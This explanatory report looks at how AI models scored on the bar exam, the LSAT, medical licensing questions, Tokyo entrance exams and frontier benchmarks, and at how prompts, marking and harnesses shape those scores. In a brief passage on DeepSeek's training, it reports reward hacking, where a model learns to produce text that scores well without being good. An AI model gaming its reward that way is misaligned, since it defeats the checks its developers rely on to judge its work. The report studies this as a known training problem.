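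GPT-3.5 also ranks lower on Martínez's figures. Its score of 213 put it at about the 2nd percentile of first-time test-takers, while GPT-4 reached the 62nd. As Martínez says, that is an impressive improvement.

### Checking the score itself

All of these percentiles depend on the 298-point score being correct. Martínez checked the multiple-choice half by running it 50 times, compared with 18 originally. GPT-4 got 75.6%, almost exactly the original 75.7%. Neither the temperature setting nor the choice between the two original prompts made a measurable difference.

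A bigger change to the prompt did affect the score. When Martínez asked GPT-4 only to "please answer the following question", it got 70.9% on the multiple-choice half, which corresponds to about 150 points and the 64th percentile of first-timers. With detailed instructions and several worked examples, it got 79.5%, or about 164 points and the 87th percentile. If the written score stays at 140, GPT-4's rank on the whole exam rises from about the 53rd percentile of first-timers to about the 68th on the same bell curve. The prompt therefore affects the rank about as much as some choices of comparison group do, and human candidates have no equivalent of it.

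He couldn't check the written half in this way, because the problem was the marking. He had three objections:

- The markers had no official rubric. They used sample answers from Maryland, which the state's examiners describe as successful but neither average nor perfect. No one knows what marks those answers got.
- The markers were lawyers, but they don't report any training in marking bar exams.
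- They knew that they were marking a model's answers. Official graders first mark 30 practice essays blind, until they agree on what each mark means.

Katz and colleagues had anticipated some of this. They say they debated each mark and tried to be conservative, and that other colleagues who looked at a selection of answers gave the same marks or higher. They also published the answers so readers could judge for themselves. Their published paper lists Martínez's critique in its references and still concludes that GPT-4 passed "by a significant margin". That conclusion compares GPT-4's points with the pass mark, so his argument about percentiles doesn't affect it.

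Martínez agrees that GPT-4 passed, and writes in *Re-Evaluating GPT-4's Bar Exam Performance* that the written marks would have to be "wildly inaccurate" to reverse that result. The margin is a little narrower than that phrase suggests. GPT-4 scored 158 on the multiple-choice half, so it needed 112 on the written half to reach 270. By the researchers' own conversion, 112 points is an average mark of about 3.4 out of 6, and they gave it 4.2. An error of 0.8 on a single essay would be unremarkable, but the same error in the same direction across all eight written questions is much less likely, especially as the outside readers were, if anything, more generous.

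GPT-4's rank on the written half is far less reliable. Martínez calculates that taking 9 points off its written score would drop it from the 42nd percentile of first-time takers to the 24th. Nine points is about a quarter of a mark per question, and untrained markers without a rubric could easily be out by that much. On the whole exam, GPT-4 would fall less, from about the 62nd percentile to the 52nd.

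### Which rank to quote

The right comparison group depends on what the percentile is for. A claim about "test takers" in general should use July candidates, or better, first-timers, so that people who fail and try again don't count twice. A comparison with lawyers should use people who passed, though passing the bar may not show much skill at legal work. This is a harsh standard, because someone who only just passes ranks at the bottom of that group. February candidates alone are probably not the right group for any question.

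Even a correct percentile means less on a licensing exam than on an admission test such as the LSAT, because bar candidates gain almost nothing from points above the pass mark and many stop studying once they expect to pass. Candidates also answer from memory, whereas a model trained on much of the internet's legal text is, as Martínez puts it, effectively taking the exam "open-book".

GPT-4's score was high enough to pass the bar exam in every state that uses it. It seems to have ranked somewhat above the middle of first-time candidates, with strong multiple-choice answers but written answers that were probably below average.

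## How did models go from passing human exams to near-perfect scores?

GPT-4 passed the bar exam in 2023, but in the same round of tests it got 20 of the 25 questions wrong on a school mathematics contest. By 2026 the best models got nearly every question right on the LSAT, on medical licensing questions and on the mathematics papers of Japan's most competitive universities. Much of the improvement comes from reasoning models, which developers began to release in September 2024.

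### Rewarding the right answer

OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) introduced the first of these models, o1. OpenAI wrote that it had used large-scale reinforcement learning to train o1 to use its chain of thought, but it gave no recipe. Partly for competitive reasons, it also hid the raw chain of thought from users and showed them a summary instead. In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek published a full recipe for training a similar model in *DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025).

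DeepSeek's researchers started from a model with 671 billion parameters that had only learned to predict text from web pages and e-books. The usual next stage is to train a model on good answers written by people. For an experimental version called R1-Zero, they skipped that stage and went straight to problems in mathematics, programming and logic whose answers a program can check. They then repeated one cycle 10,400 times:

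1. The model writes 16 attempts at each of 32 problems. The prompt asks for reasoning first and an answer second, with no advice on how to reason.
2. A program marks every attempt. It compares a mathematical answer with the key, or runs a piece of code on test cases. It also gives credit for putting the reasoning and the answer in the right places.
3. The training software compares each attempt with the others at the same problem. It adjusts the model's parameters to make the better attempts more probable and the worse ones less so.

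The comparison in step 3 is a short formula,

A = (r − mean) / standard deviation,

where r is the reward for one attempt, and the mean and standard deviation come from all 16 attempts at that problem. Suppose that 4 of the 16 are right and get a reward of 1, while the other 12 get 0. (This ignores the credit for layout.) The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each correct attempt gets an A of about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. If only one attempt is right, its A rises to about +3.9, so a rare success pushes the model harder. If all 16 are right, or all 16 wrong, there is nothing to compare and the problem has no effect. The problems therefore need to be hard, but not so hard that the model never solves them.

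No one graded the reasoning itself, but it grew during training from hundreds of tokens to thousands, and the model checked earlier steps and switched between approaches more often. At one point, the word "wait" suddenly became common in passages where the model went back over its working. Some of the improvement came from allowing more text. When the researchers doubled the length limit to 65,536 tokens late in training, both accuracy and length jumped.

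The starting model was trained on a great deal of mathematics and code, along with web pages containing answers by OpenAI's models, before the last stage of training, which used only reinforcement learning. DeepSeek presents the reasoning as emerging from reinforcement learning alone, but also says that the earlier training let the model produce plausible solutions, which reinforcement learning could then pick out and strengthen.

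R1-Zero's output was hard to read and sometimes mixed English and Chinese in one chain of thought. To make the released model, DeepSeek-R1, the researchers added training on several thousand readable examples, more reinforcement learning, and training on general writing and people's preferences. These changes lowered some scores, including the one on a Chinese mathematics olympiad, which fell from 88.1% to 78.8%.

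DeepSeek's researchers also trained much smaller models to imitate R1's written reasoning, a method called distillation. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026), which retraces how they developed R1, reports that a distilled model with 32 billion parameters scored 72.6% on a US mathematics exam, while one trained directly with reinforcement learning scored 47.0%.

### Before and after on a maths exam

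That exam was the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), which US school pupils qualify for by doing well on the AMC papers that GPT-4 had struggled with. It has 15 problems, each with a numerical answer. On the 2024 papers, GPT-4o, OpenAI's general-purpose model at the time, solved an average of 1.8 problems, or 12%. With one attempt per problem, o1 averaged 11.1, or 74%.

More computation per question raised the score further. Taking the most common answer from 64 attempts brought o1 to 12.5 problems, and using a separate scoring model to choose among 1,000 attempts brought it to 13.9. OpenAI wrote that o1 ranked among the top 500 students in the US, but this ranking used the 13.9 score, for which o1 had 1,000 attempts at each question while students had one.

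OpenAI found that o1's accuracy on AIME rose steadily with computing power, both in training and while answering. Its charts use a logarithmic scale, so each further gain required multiplying the computing power. Extra attempts do little without the training, though. A vote over 64 attempts raised GPT-4o only from 9.3% to 13.4%. (Those figures are from the appendix to OpenAI's post, which disagrees with the 12% in the main text.)

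DeepSeek's result is the cleaner comparison because it follows one model through training. R1-Zero began at 15.6% on the same exam and finished at 77.9% for a single attempt, or 86.7% with voting. The first version of the paper reported 71.0% instead of 77.9%. The released R1 scored 79.8%.

The gains were uneven across tests. From GPT-4o to o1, the score on the MATH competition problems rose from 60.3% to 94.8%, while the score on MMLU, a broad test of 57 subjects, rose only from 88.0% to 90.8%. ARC Prize found that o1 scored modestly on its test of abstract puzzles. When OpenAI asked people to compare anonymous answers from GPT-4o and an early version of o1, they strongly preferred o1's answers for mathematics, coding and data analysis, but didn't prefer them for some language tasks.

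### A perfect run on the LSAT

The law-school admission test (LSAT) is a useful check on these results because it tests argument and reading, not mathematics. GPT-4 had scored 163 on it. In *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score*, Ku (2026) gave the test to eight reasoning models, all at least a generation old by late 2026.

The main test was the April 2025 LSAT, with 50 questions on logical reasoning and 27 on reading comprehension. According to the developers' stated dates, every model's training data ended before the test was released. Ku added 1,037 questions from ten older tests to increase statistical power. Ku gave each model one question at a time, even when several questions shared a passage. In the default prompt, Ku asked only for the answer. The table shows the share of questions answered correctly with that prompt, including results for the two models whose chain of thought, or "thinking",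 Ku could switch off.

| Model | April 2025 test (77) | Same, thinking off | Older tests (1,037) | Same, thinking off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 98.7% | 93.5% | 98.8% | 95.5% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 98.7% | 90.9% | 97.9% | 95.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 96.1% | – | 98.6% | – |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 98.7% | – | 97.7% | – |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 100% | – | 97.2% | – |
| QwQ-32B | 92.2% | – | 93.2% | – |
| R1 Distill 7B | 55.8% | – | 56.7% | – |
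| R1 Distill Llama 8B | 53.2% | – | 63.2% | – |

Kimi K2 Thinking, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, answered all 77 questions correctly. DeepSeek-R1 missed one with the default prompt but none with two other prompts. One of those prompts assigned it the role of an expert LSAT instructor, and the other limited its answer to a single letter. On the official scale, a test with one mistake still earned the maximum score of 180, so GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4 also had top scores.

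A perfect run on 77 questions is one draw, and Kimi's other draws were a little worse. It got 76 and 74 right under the other two prompts, 76 with the answer options shuffled, and 75 in a further run. On the older tests it missed 29 questions. If 97.2% is its true rate, the chance of a perfect 77 is

0.972⁷⁷ ≈ 0.11.

The same calculation for the six larger models, using each model's accuracy on the older tests, gives an expected 1.2 perfect runs under the default prompt. Ku observed one. The perfect score is therefore about what luck would produce among models that each answer 93% to 99% of questions correctly, and those accuracy rates are the more important finding.

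The expert who reviewed some of the study's training material had scored 180 on the LSAT, although Ku writes that even the strongest human performers fall short of that score. Ku also describes the test as having been, until now, "a threshold only the human mind could cross". The median score among people admitted to Harvard Law School is 174.

Changing the prompt or shuffling the answer options, which used to shift models' scores, made little difference here. GPT-4's multiple-choice score on the bar exam had varied by almost nine points depending on the prompt. Across Ku's three prompts, none of the six larger models' scores on the older tests varied by more than a point, and shuffling the options had even less effect.

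Voting over five attempts also added less than two points for those models. Ku concludes that their remaining errors are "deterministic", the same wrong answer every time, but the study's own numbers don't fit that very well. In the voting experiment, the vote corrected 18 of the roughly 28 errors in GPT-5's first attempts at the 1,037 questions, and the gain was small because there were so few errors to correct.

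Switching thinking off had a clearer effect. On the April 2025 test, GPT-5 got four fewer questions right without thinking and Claude Opus 4 got six fewer, the source of the headline figure of up to 8 points. On the older tests, GPT-5 lost 3.4 points and Claude Opus 4 lost 2.5, which are better estimates because those tests had many more questions. GPT-5's 3.4-point loss meant almost four times as many mistakes as it made with thinking on. Almost all of Claude Opus 4's loss was in logical reasoning, and its reading comprehension hardly changed.

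Still, both models answered more than 90% of the questions correctly with thinking off. Writing out the reasoning accounts for only the last few points, so the rest of the improvement over GPT-4 must have other causes. One may be reinforcement learning, because the changes it makes to a model's parameters remain whether or not the model writes a chain of thought during the exam. Ku's experiment can't separate this effect from those of better data or larger models.

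A full chain of thought isn't enough on its own either. The two small models, distilled from DeepSeek-R1, write theirs in R1's format and style, but they scored below 64% under the default prompt. In one LSAT question, an argument about the history of paper currency works only if some playing cards were made of paper. R1 identified this missing assumption. The 7-billion-parameter model wrote fluent reasoning but missed it, choosing instead an assumption about whether the cards were available in Massachusetts before 1690.

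Ku tried to improve that small model by training a copy of it to grade reasoning. The copy learned from 209 questions, using the official explanations of why each option was right or wrong, and then picked the best-reasoned of five attempts. The score on the April 2025 test rose from 40 of 77 to 49, while a simple vote reached 43. This is one small model on one small test, but the result suggests that how well a model reasons matters, as well as whether it reasons at all.

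### Medical licensing exams since ChatGPT

In early 2023, ChatGPT scored near or below the pass mark on US medical licensing questions. The most common test of this kind is now MedQA, a set of 1,273 four-option questions based on the US exam. In October 2026, Freyer, Glauert and colleagues ran 15 set-ups of ordinary language models on it for *Benchmarking decision models against generative large language models on medical multiple-choice questions*. The best, GPT-6.1 Sol, got 96.86% right, missing 40 questions, without pictures, a search engine or other tools. The questions have been public for years, and Freyer and colleagues warn that the models may have seen them in training.

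*From Small to Large* (Nananukul and Kejriwal, 2026) tested 14 models on the same MedQA questions in September 2026, and the best scored 94.7%. The lowest score was 67.5%, still above the roughly 60% that a candidate needs to pass, even though the group included models of 4 to 9 billion parameters, which are small enough to run on a hospital's own computers. Every model did worse on MedBullets, a newer set of clinical cases written for people revising for the exam, with scores 5.5 to 16.2 points lower than on MedQA. The best score on MedBullets was 89.1%, so "near-perfect" describes results on MedQA better than results on medical questions in general.

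Freyer and colleagues also tested whether more reasoning helps by running three models at a lower and a higher effort setting. The higher setting changed accuracy by +1.0, −0.9 and +1.3 points, none of them statistically significant, and the most accurate model overall was on its low setting. On AIME, by contrast, extra computation kept raising scores. More reasoning can help a model solve a maths problem, but it can't supply a fact the model never learned, such as a drug interaction.

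Some written reasoning does help on medical exams, however. *The LLENS Platform for On-Premises Large Language Model Agents* (2026), a study from a Japanese university hospital, tested three openly available models on Japan's medical licensing exam, which is worth about 500 points. With thinking on, they scored 475 to 481 on the 2026 exam. Turning it off lowered their scores by 8 to 25 points on that exam and by 21 to 38 points on the 2025 exam. In percentage terms, these drops are close to the LSAT result.

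These results all come from multiple-choice medical questions. They are a poor guide to how models do on the bar exam, where half the marks are for writing, or on accounting and finance exams, which test different knowledge and require a lot of calculation.

### Three attempts at the University of Tokyo

General chatbots have now passed the University of Tokyo entrance exam, the old goal of the Todai Robot project. LifePrompt, an AI company in Tokyo, has given OpenAI's latest model the exam each year since 2024. Qazinform's *ChatGPT passes Japan top universities' entrance exams with highest scores*, which carries a report by the Kyodo news agency, describes the results. GPT-4 fell short of the minimum passing score in 2024. In 2025 o1 passed. In 2026 ChatGPT 5.2 Thinking scored higher than the best successful applicant, both there and at Kyoto University:

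| Exam, 2026 | Best successful applicant | ChatGPT 5.2 Thinking |
|---|---|---|
| Tokyo, sciences (out of 550) | 453 | 503 |
| Tokyo, humanities (out of 550) | 434 | 452 |
| Kyoto, medicine | 1,098 | 1,176 |
| Kyoto, law | 734 | 771 |

ChatGPT therefore outscored the top candidate in one of Japan's most selective groups. The science figure of 453 comes from the track that leads to medicine, which is the hardest to enter.

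ChatGPT's result in the Tokyo science exam depended on its improvement in mathematics. Asia News Network's *ChatGPT ‘passes’ U. of Tokyo’s entrance exam with top score* (2026) reports that ChatGPT scored 120 out of 120 on the science mathematics paper, up from 38 a year earlier. With the earlier mark, its total would have been 421, well short of the best applicant's. The article also quotes a company official as saying that ChatGPT had not come within range of passing "last year", which contradicts Kyodo. "Last year" may be a mistake for 2024, since the official adds that reaching the top took two years.

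The total includes the national entrance exam that applicants to both universities take first. Kyodo News' *ChatGPT earns perfect scores in 9 entrance exam subjects* reports that ChatGPT scored 97% on this exam across 15 subjects, and that its lowest score was 90%, in Japanese.

Models from two of OpenAI's competitors also reached this level, according to results in The Asia Business Daily's *AI Models Take University of Tokyo Exam... Surpass Top Human Scores*, which relays a report in the business newspaper Nikkei. Google's Gemini 3 Pro Preview scored 496 in the Tokyo science exam, also well above the best applicant. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 passed every track, including medicine at both universities.

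The exact totals warrant some caution. LifePrompt, which ran the test, has a commercial interest in promoting AI. Teachers from Kawaijuku, a large chain of cram schools, marked the written answers, so those marks estimate what the university's own examiners would have given. It is unclear from the press accounts whether the teachers knew they were marking a machine's work, or whether LifePrompt ran each paper more than once. The 50-point lead in science could absorb a lot of generous marking, but a few generous marks on essays could account for the 18-point lead in humanities.

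### Essays

ChatGPT's worst result at Tokyo was in world history, an essay paper, where it got only 25% of the marks, compared with 90% in English. According to The Asia Business Daily, it was judged to have the knowledge but to connect it weakly, and some of its answers exceeded the length limit. Kyodo applies the 25% more broadly, to essay-style questions "in subjects like World History".

Answer length can't be the whole explanation, because Tokyo's mathematics paper also requires written working, and the markers praised ChatGPT's arguments as close to model answers. A year earlier, the previous model had lost many marks on that paper for poor explanations. Unlike a mathematics problem, a history essay has no result that a program can check.

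The kind of reinforcement learning that raised the AIME scores depends on checking whether answers are correct. Science News' *A look under the hood of DeepSeek's AI models* explains that a solution in mathematics or code earns 1 if correct and 0 if not, whereas judging whether people will like a piece of text is subjective. DeepSeek's researchers trained a second model to approximate human judgement of general answers. They found that training against this kind of model for too long can lead to reward hacking, in which the model being trained produces text that scores well without being good. They therefore used the second model only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in the final round of training. DeepSeek-AI lists writing among the tasks for which a reliable reward is still hard to build.

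This would also explain why models have improved more slowly at essays than at mathematics since GPT-4, which itself scored no higher than GPT-3.5 on GRE Writing or AP English. It is only a partial explanation, because Gemini, a reasoning model, got 80% from Japanese cram-school teachers on the same world history exam and 70% on Japanese history. With one exam and one set of markers, it's hard to say whether ChatGPT's 25% reflects a general weakness or a poor fit with what this exam rewards.

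In medicine, the gap appears even when answers are only a few words long. When Nananukul and Kejriwal removed the options from the exam questions and asked models to write their own answers, average accuracy fell from 82.3% to 50.9%. Another language model marked each answer by comparing it with the official one. Some of the fall may come from the questions themselves, since a question written with four options can have more than one defensible answer without them.

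## How have models done on tests chosen because earlier models failed them?

Once every leading model scores above 90% on a test, the scores no longer distinguish them. MMLU had reached that point by January 2025, according to *Humanity's Last Exam* (2025), less than five years after GPT-3 scored 43.9% on it. Researchers responded by choosing questions that the models of the day got wrong. They wrote four of the best-known tests of this kind for machines: GPQA, Humanity's Last Exam, FrontierMath and ARC-AGI. A fifth, the International Mathematical Olympiad, is a contest for school students that was already hard enough.

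### Science questions that web access doesn't solve

GPQA (Graduate-Level Google-Proof Q&A) has 448 four-option questions in biology, physics and chemistry, written by specialists. *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026) reports that people who had or were studying for a doctorate in the relevant field got 65% right, or 74% after discounting errors they identified in retrospect. Skilled people from other fields got 34%, nine points above guessing, even though they spent over half an hour per question on average and could search the web freely.

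Most published scores are for GPQA Diamond, a subset of 198 questions. A question went into Diamond if both specialists who checked it got it right and most of the outsiders got it wrong. The original human scores can't serve as a baseline for Diamond, because this rule guarantees that those specialists score 100%. A fair human score requires new specialists. OpenAI recruited some with doctorates when it announced o1 in 2024, and reported that o1 was the first model to beat them.

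GPT-4 scored 39% when the benchmark came out, not much better than the outsiders. OpenAI reported 96% for GPT-6 Astra, its flagship model of September 2026. Astra therefore missed about eight of the 198 questions, and some of those may have wrong answer keys. A model scoring 94% would have missed only about four more. In May 2026, *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* still described Diamond as a meaningful way to separate the best models, but that is hard to maintain with so few errors left.

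### An exam that starts near zero

Humanity's Last Exam covers far more subjects. Specialists in fields from topology and quantum mechanics to linguistics and political science contributed its 2,500 questions, according to *SCOPE* (2025). The questions are multiple-choice or short-answer, and many include an image or diagram.

The organisers kept a question only if leading models of the time failed it. This made a low score almost inevitable for OpenAI's o1, which scored 8% in early 2025. A model might still get a few questions right on a second try, because it draws its words partly at random. The 8% therefore mostly reflects how the organisers picked the questions, and is a poor measure of how far o1 was from a human specialist.

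Screening also makes later models look more improved than they are. Suppose two equally good models each answer 70% of a large pool of questions correctly, and their mistakes are unrelated. On a test made up of the questions the first model missed, the first would score 0% and the second 70%. Real models share many of their mistakes, so the effect on this exam must be much smaller. But some of the early rise above 8% would probably have happened without any real improvement.

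No overall human score exists for comparison. Each question needs a specialist in one narrow area, so a topologist has no advantage on the linguistics questions. The organisers could in principle have given every question to a second specialist in the same field and averaged the results. Like the "expert" estimate for MMLU, that average would describe the combined performance of many specialists rather than that of any one person.

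By September 2026 the best reported score on Humanity's Last Exam was about 61%, on the text-only questions. Leaving out the questions with images is unlikely to explain much of the 53-point rise. The exam is also the only one of the five tests on which the best models are still well short of the ceiling. noze's *GPT-6 Astra*, an article on an Italian technology site, points out that Astra came last on this exam in OpenAI's own tables, which also show it nearly perfect on research mathematics. One possible reason is that many of the exam's questions depend on obscure facts, which longer reasoning can't supply.

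### Gold medals and perfect scores

The International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) has the best human comparison of the five, because hundreds of people sit the same paper every year. Contestants must be under 20. They write full proofs for six problems over two days, in sessions of four and a half hours. Each proof earns up to 7 points, for a maximum of 42.

In 2024 two Google DeepMind systems, AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2, scored 28 points, one short of gold. Experts first had to translate the problems into formal languages that a program can check, and the systems needed two to three days of computation (Google DeepMind, 2025).

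A year later, Google's Gemini Deep Think and an OpenAI language model each scored 35 points, the cutoff for gold, working in ordinary language within the contest's time limits. The Express Tribune says 67 of the 630 contestants reached that cutoff. IMO coordinators marked Gemini's proofs, and the IMO's president publicly confirmed the score. Former medallists marked OpenAI's proofs, according to *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026).

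These results were better than most users could get. OpenAI's model was experimental, and *MathArena* (2025) found that the models it tested scored below 40% on the same problems. Gemini used no tools, but the software developer Simon Willison notes that Google gave it sample solutions and hints.

At the 2026 olympiad in Shanghai, seven of 666 contestants got full marks. Several companies and research groups reported that their systems had solved everything too, but the marking behind these reports varied a lot:

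| System | Result on the 2026 problems | Who or what did the marking |
|---|---|---|
| Huawei's Celia | 42 of 42 | IMO organisers, by the company's account |
| Xiaohongshu's dots-note-3.0 | 42 of 42 | IMO organisers, by the company's account |
| NVIDIA's Nemotron system | 30 of 42 | Official IMO graders |
| Models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Axiom Math and Moonshot AI | 42 of 42 each | AI agents, in an investor's test |
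| Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 | All six problems | Another AI model, with past medallists reviewing its audits |
| Humanize Olympiad Agents | All six, in formal versions | Pass or fail, with no partial credit |

According to The Standard's *AI catches up with humans to score 100 at top maths contest*, the two Chinese companies received the problems after the human contestants had finished, had a fixed time limit, and sent their solutions to the organisers. Xiaohongshu said the rules strictly prohibited human intervention. *Premieră mondială* (2026), an article in the Romanian newspaper Jurnalul, also says that both scores came from the official process. Both reports rely on the companies' own statements, whereas DeepMind could quote the IMO's president the year before.

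The same Romanian article separates these two scores from four others that most press reports treated as equivalent. Deedy Das, a partner at the investment firm Menlo Ventures, tested the models behind those four scores himself and used Claude-based agents to mark their answers.

How much can an AI marker get wrong? NVIDIA's entry provides a direct check, because both the IMO and AI models marked the same proofs. Moshkov, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold*, describe how the system worked:

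1. Three versions of NVIDIA's Nemotron model write 384 attempts at each problem, using eight different prompts.
2. Two of the versions judge every proof eight times each. The system accepts a proof only if all 16 judgements call it complete and correct.
3. If no proof passes, the system sends up to 16 of the best ones back with criticisms, and the models write 192 revised attempts. This can go on for eight rounds in all.
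4. The three versions score each finalist 48 times on the olympiad's scale of 0 to 7, and the system submits the proof with the highest average.

The official graders gave full marks on four problems and one point on each of the other two, for a total of 30, one point above the gold cutoff. The system's own judges had scored it at about 32 during the contest, and a separate panel of AI models later did the same. The two-point error came entirely from Problems 3 and 6, where both sets of AI judges gave credit to flawed proofs. Those are the hard problems that separate a gold medal from a perfect score, so perfect scores that only AI agents have checked are weaker evidence than official ones.

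The result for Claude Fable 5 is better supported. The *AutoFyn Technical Report* (2026) gave a proof 7 points if it was complete and 0 if any essential step lacked a proof. A different model from the one that wrote the proof audited it, and three past medallists reviewed the audits. Fable 5 solved all six problems in two harnesses. In the last row of the table, *Humanize Olympiad Agents* (2026) used formal versions of the problems, which leave little room for generous marking. But someone else had already translated the problems into formal language, a step that human contestants don't need and that experts also did for DeepMind in 2024.

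Several systems could probably solve the whole 2026 paper, even if some individual claims are shaky. A score of 35 in 2025 was well above the median contestant's but below those of the best contestants, five of whom had perfect scores. A score of 42 in 2026 ties with the best. Cline (2026), a company that makes a coding agent, reports a median contestant score of 16 points. An open model with 35 billion parameters also scored 16 in its own test.

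People and models use very different resources to get these scores. NVIDIA's whole run took 4,800 hours of graphics-processor time and generated about 2.3 billion tokens. The system kept working after the deadline, which helped a little. Nearly eight and a half hours into the search, it found a better solution to Problem 6, which independent mathematicians gave 4 points out of 7.

A model's score also depends on its harness. GLM 5.2, an open Chinese model, averaged 20.7 points in its developer's own coding agent and 32.0 in AutoFyn, enough to pass the gold cutoff with no change to the model. The people who measured this had built AutoFyn, so they had an interest in the result. The models they classed as below the frontier didn't solve Problem 3 with either harness in a total of 18 runs.

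### Research mathematics with answers a program can check

FrontierMath is a set of mathematics problems that expert mathematicians wrote for Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress. Only a few of the problems are public. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* describes the first three tiers as ranging from undergraduate to advanced graduate level. Tier 4 is research-level mathematics.

A typical FrontierMath problem takes a researcher in the right branch of mathematics several hours, and the hardest ones take days. Those times are the only human comparison for Tier 4, and they don't measure what share of its problems a specialist would solve.

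Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* lets a model run Python code and use up to a million tokens on each problem. The model submits a short program that produces the answer, and it scores a point if the answer is right. It doesn't have to prove the answer, so a correct guess counts in full, whereas an olympiad grader would look for gaps in the argument.

When Epoch announced Tier 4 in July 2025, the best model was OpenAI's o4-mini. Manifold's *What will be the best performance on FrontierMath Tier 4*, a question on a prediction market, recorded its score as 6.25%. That is three of the 48 private problems in the original set. Later scores on that set were:

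| Model | Score | Problems solved, of 48 |
|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 6% | 3 |
| GPT-5 Pro | 13% | 6 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 19% | 9 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 38% | 18 |

Gemini's score may be a little low because three of its 48 attempts failed for technical reasons and were counted as wrong, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)*. Epoch also raised the token limit tenfold in November 2025, after noticing that models were running out, so part of the rise in scores came from the higher limit.

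In June 2026 Epoch released a corrected version. It fixed 12 of the original 50 Tier 4 problems and removed seven, leaving 43, of which 41 are private. Astra scored 97.6% on the corrected set in September 2026, which OpenAI rounds to 98%. That score corresponds to 40 correct answers on the 41 private problems.

The scores of 6% and 97.6% aren't quite comparable, because some problems in the original set had faulty answers and a model could not have earned full credit on them. Even a perfect mathematician might have scored well below 97.6% on that set. But the errors can explain only part of the rise. If o4-mini had received credit for all 19 problems that Epoch later corrected or removed, its score would still have been below 50%.

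A more serious worry is that OpenAI paid for FrontierMath and can see 28 of the original 48 private problems in Tier 4, with their solutions. Epoch withholds the other 20. If this access had helped OpenAI's models, they should do better on the 28. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports that GPT-5.4 Pro instead solved 25% of the problems OpenAI could see and 55% of those it couldn't. On Tiers 1 to 3 it did better on the visible problems, by 52% to 42%, but Epoch treats neither difference as statistically significant. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* reports a similar result for GPT-5 Pro, which solved eight problems over two runs, five of them hidden from OpenAI.

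So there is no sign that those two models had an unfair advantage. The concern barely applies to Astra's results on the hidden problems, which OpenAI had never seen. Astra missed only one problem in total, so it must have solved nearly all the hidden ones.

### Puzzles that people find easy

Specialists struggle with FrontierMath, but the ARC Prize Foundation designs its ARC-AGI tests (AGI stands for artificial general intelligence) to be "easy for humans, hard for AI" (*ARC Prize 2025*, 2026). In the first two versions, the test-taker sees a few pairs of coloured grids, each pair showing a pattern before and after a change, and must work out the rule and apply it to a new grid.

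The first version of ARC-AGI dates from 2019. A preview of OpenAI's o3 scored very well on it in late 2024, and *ARC-AGI-2* (2025) presents the second version as a harder replacement. ARC Prize tried the new puzzles on members of the public and kept those that at least two people had solved within two attempts, though no single person needed to solve them all. Humanity's Last Exam instead selected questions that existing models had failed.

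Models did poorly on the second version at first. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026) reports that 1,455 teams entered a 2025 contest on it and the winner scored 24%. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 reached 37.6% at a cost of $2.20 per puzzle. The company Poetiq reached 54%, at $30 per puzzle, by having Gemini 3 Pro revise its solutions repeatedly.

ARC-AGI-3, from 2026, replaces the grids with simple turn-based games that come without instructions. Players have to work out the controls, the goal and how to reach it. ARC Prize reports in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* that it set the human baseline by having about 500 people, not selected for puzzle skill, play the games. The baseline for each level is the median number of actions among those who completed it. Players score higher for finishing and for using fewer actions.

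ARC Prize says that humans can solve 100% of the games, which doesn't mean that a typical person scores 100%. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from the official gameplay logs that the average human tester scored 48% on the public games. OpenAI has an interest in a low human figure, but the gap is plausible because the baseline for each level excludes everyone who gave up on it.

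### Two scores on one day

GPT-5.5 scored 0.4% on ARC-AGI-3, and its successor, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 7.8%. OpenAI's researchers were puzzled because Sol had done well at commercial video games. In July 2026 they looked at how the official harness handled Sol's memory and found that the harness deleted the model's private reasoning after every move. It gave Sol a record of its past moves with brief notes, but not the plans behind them, and dropped the oldest moves once the record passed 175,000 characters.

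OpenAI changed both settings in its own harness, which kept Sol's reasoning and replaced the older part of the record with a summary when it grew too long, a process OpenAI calls compaction. Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. Sol also wrote about a sixth as much text, because it no longer had to work out the game again on every move.

When Astra came out in September, ARC Prize tested it both ways on games it doesn't publish. The Standard harness carries forward only the notes that the model chooses to keep. The Provider Adapter harness preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves and uses compaction. Developers can set how much a model reasons before it acts, and ARC Prize ran Astra at six levels of effort:

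| Reasoning effort | Standard | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The well-known figures of 62.7% and 99.9% are the best in each column, but they come from different effort settings. At "max" effort, changing the harness raised the score by 36 points. Effort made a large difference with the Standard harness but almost none with the Provider Adapter. The 99.9% run was cheaper, at about $19,000 compared with $26,000 for the 62.7% run.

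In the Standard harness, Astra oddly did better with no reasoning than with a little. A model that can't reason privately may write more of its thinking in its visible notes, which that harness keeps, but this is a guess.

The right score depends on the comparison. The Standard harness is better for ranking models from different companies, since they all play through the same simple interface. ARC Prize also believes a future AGI should be able to manage with it. The Provider Adapter seems fairer to the model in a comparison with people, because human testers could remember their thinking from one move earlier. With that harness and "max" effort, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels.

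Comparing scores across the two harnesses exaggerates progress. According to TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, the comparison that spread after the launch was Astra's 99.9% against Sol's 7.8%, and TNW had printed it too. In the Standard harness, Astra scored 62.7% and Sol 7.8%, which is still a very large improvement for one generation of models.

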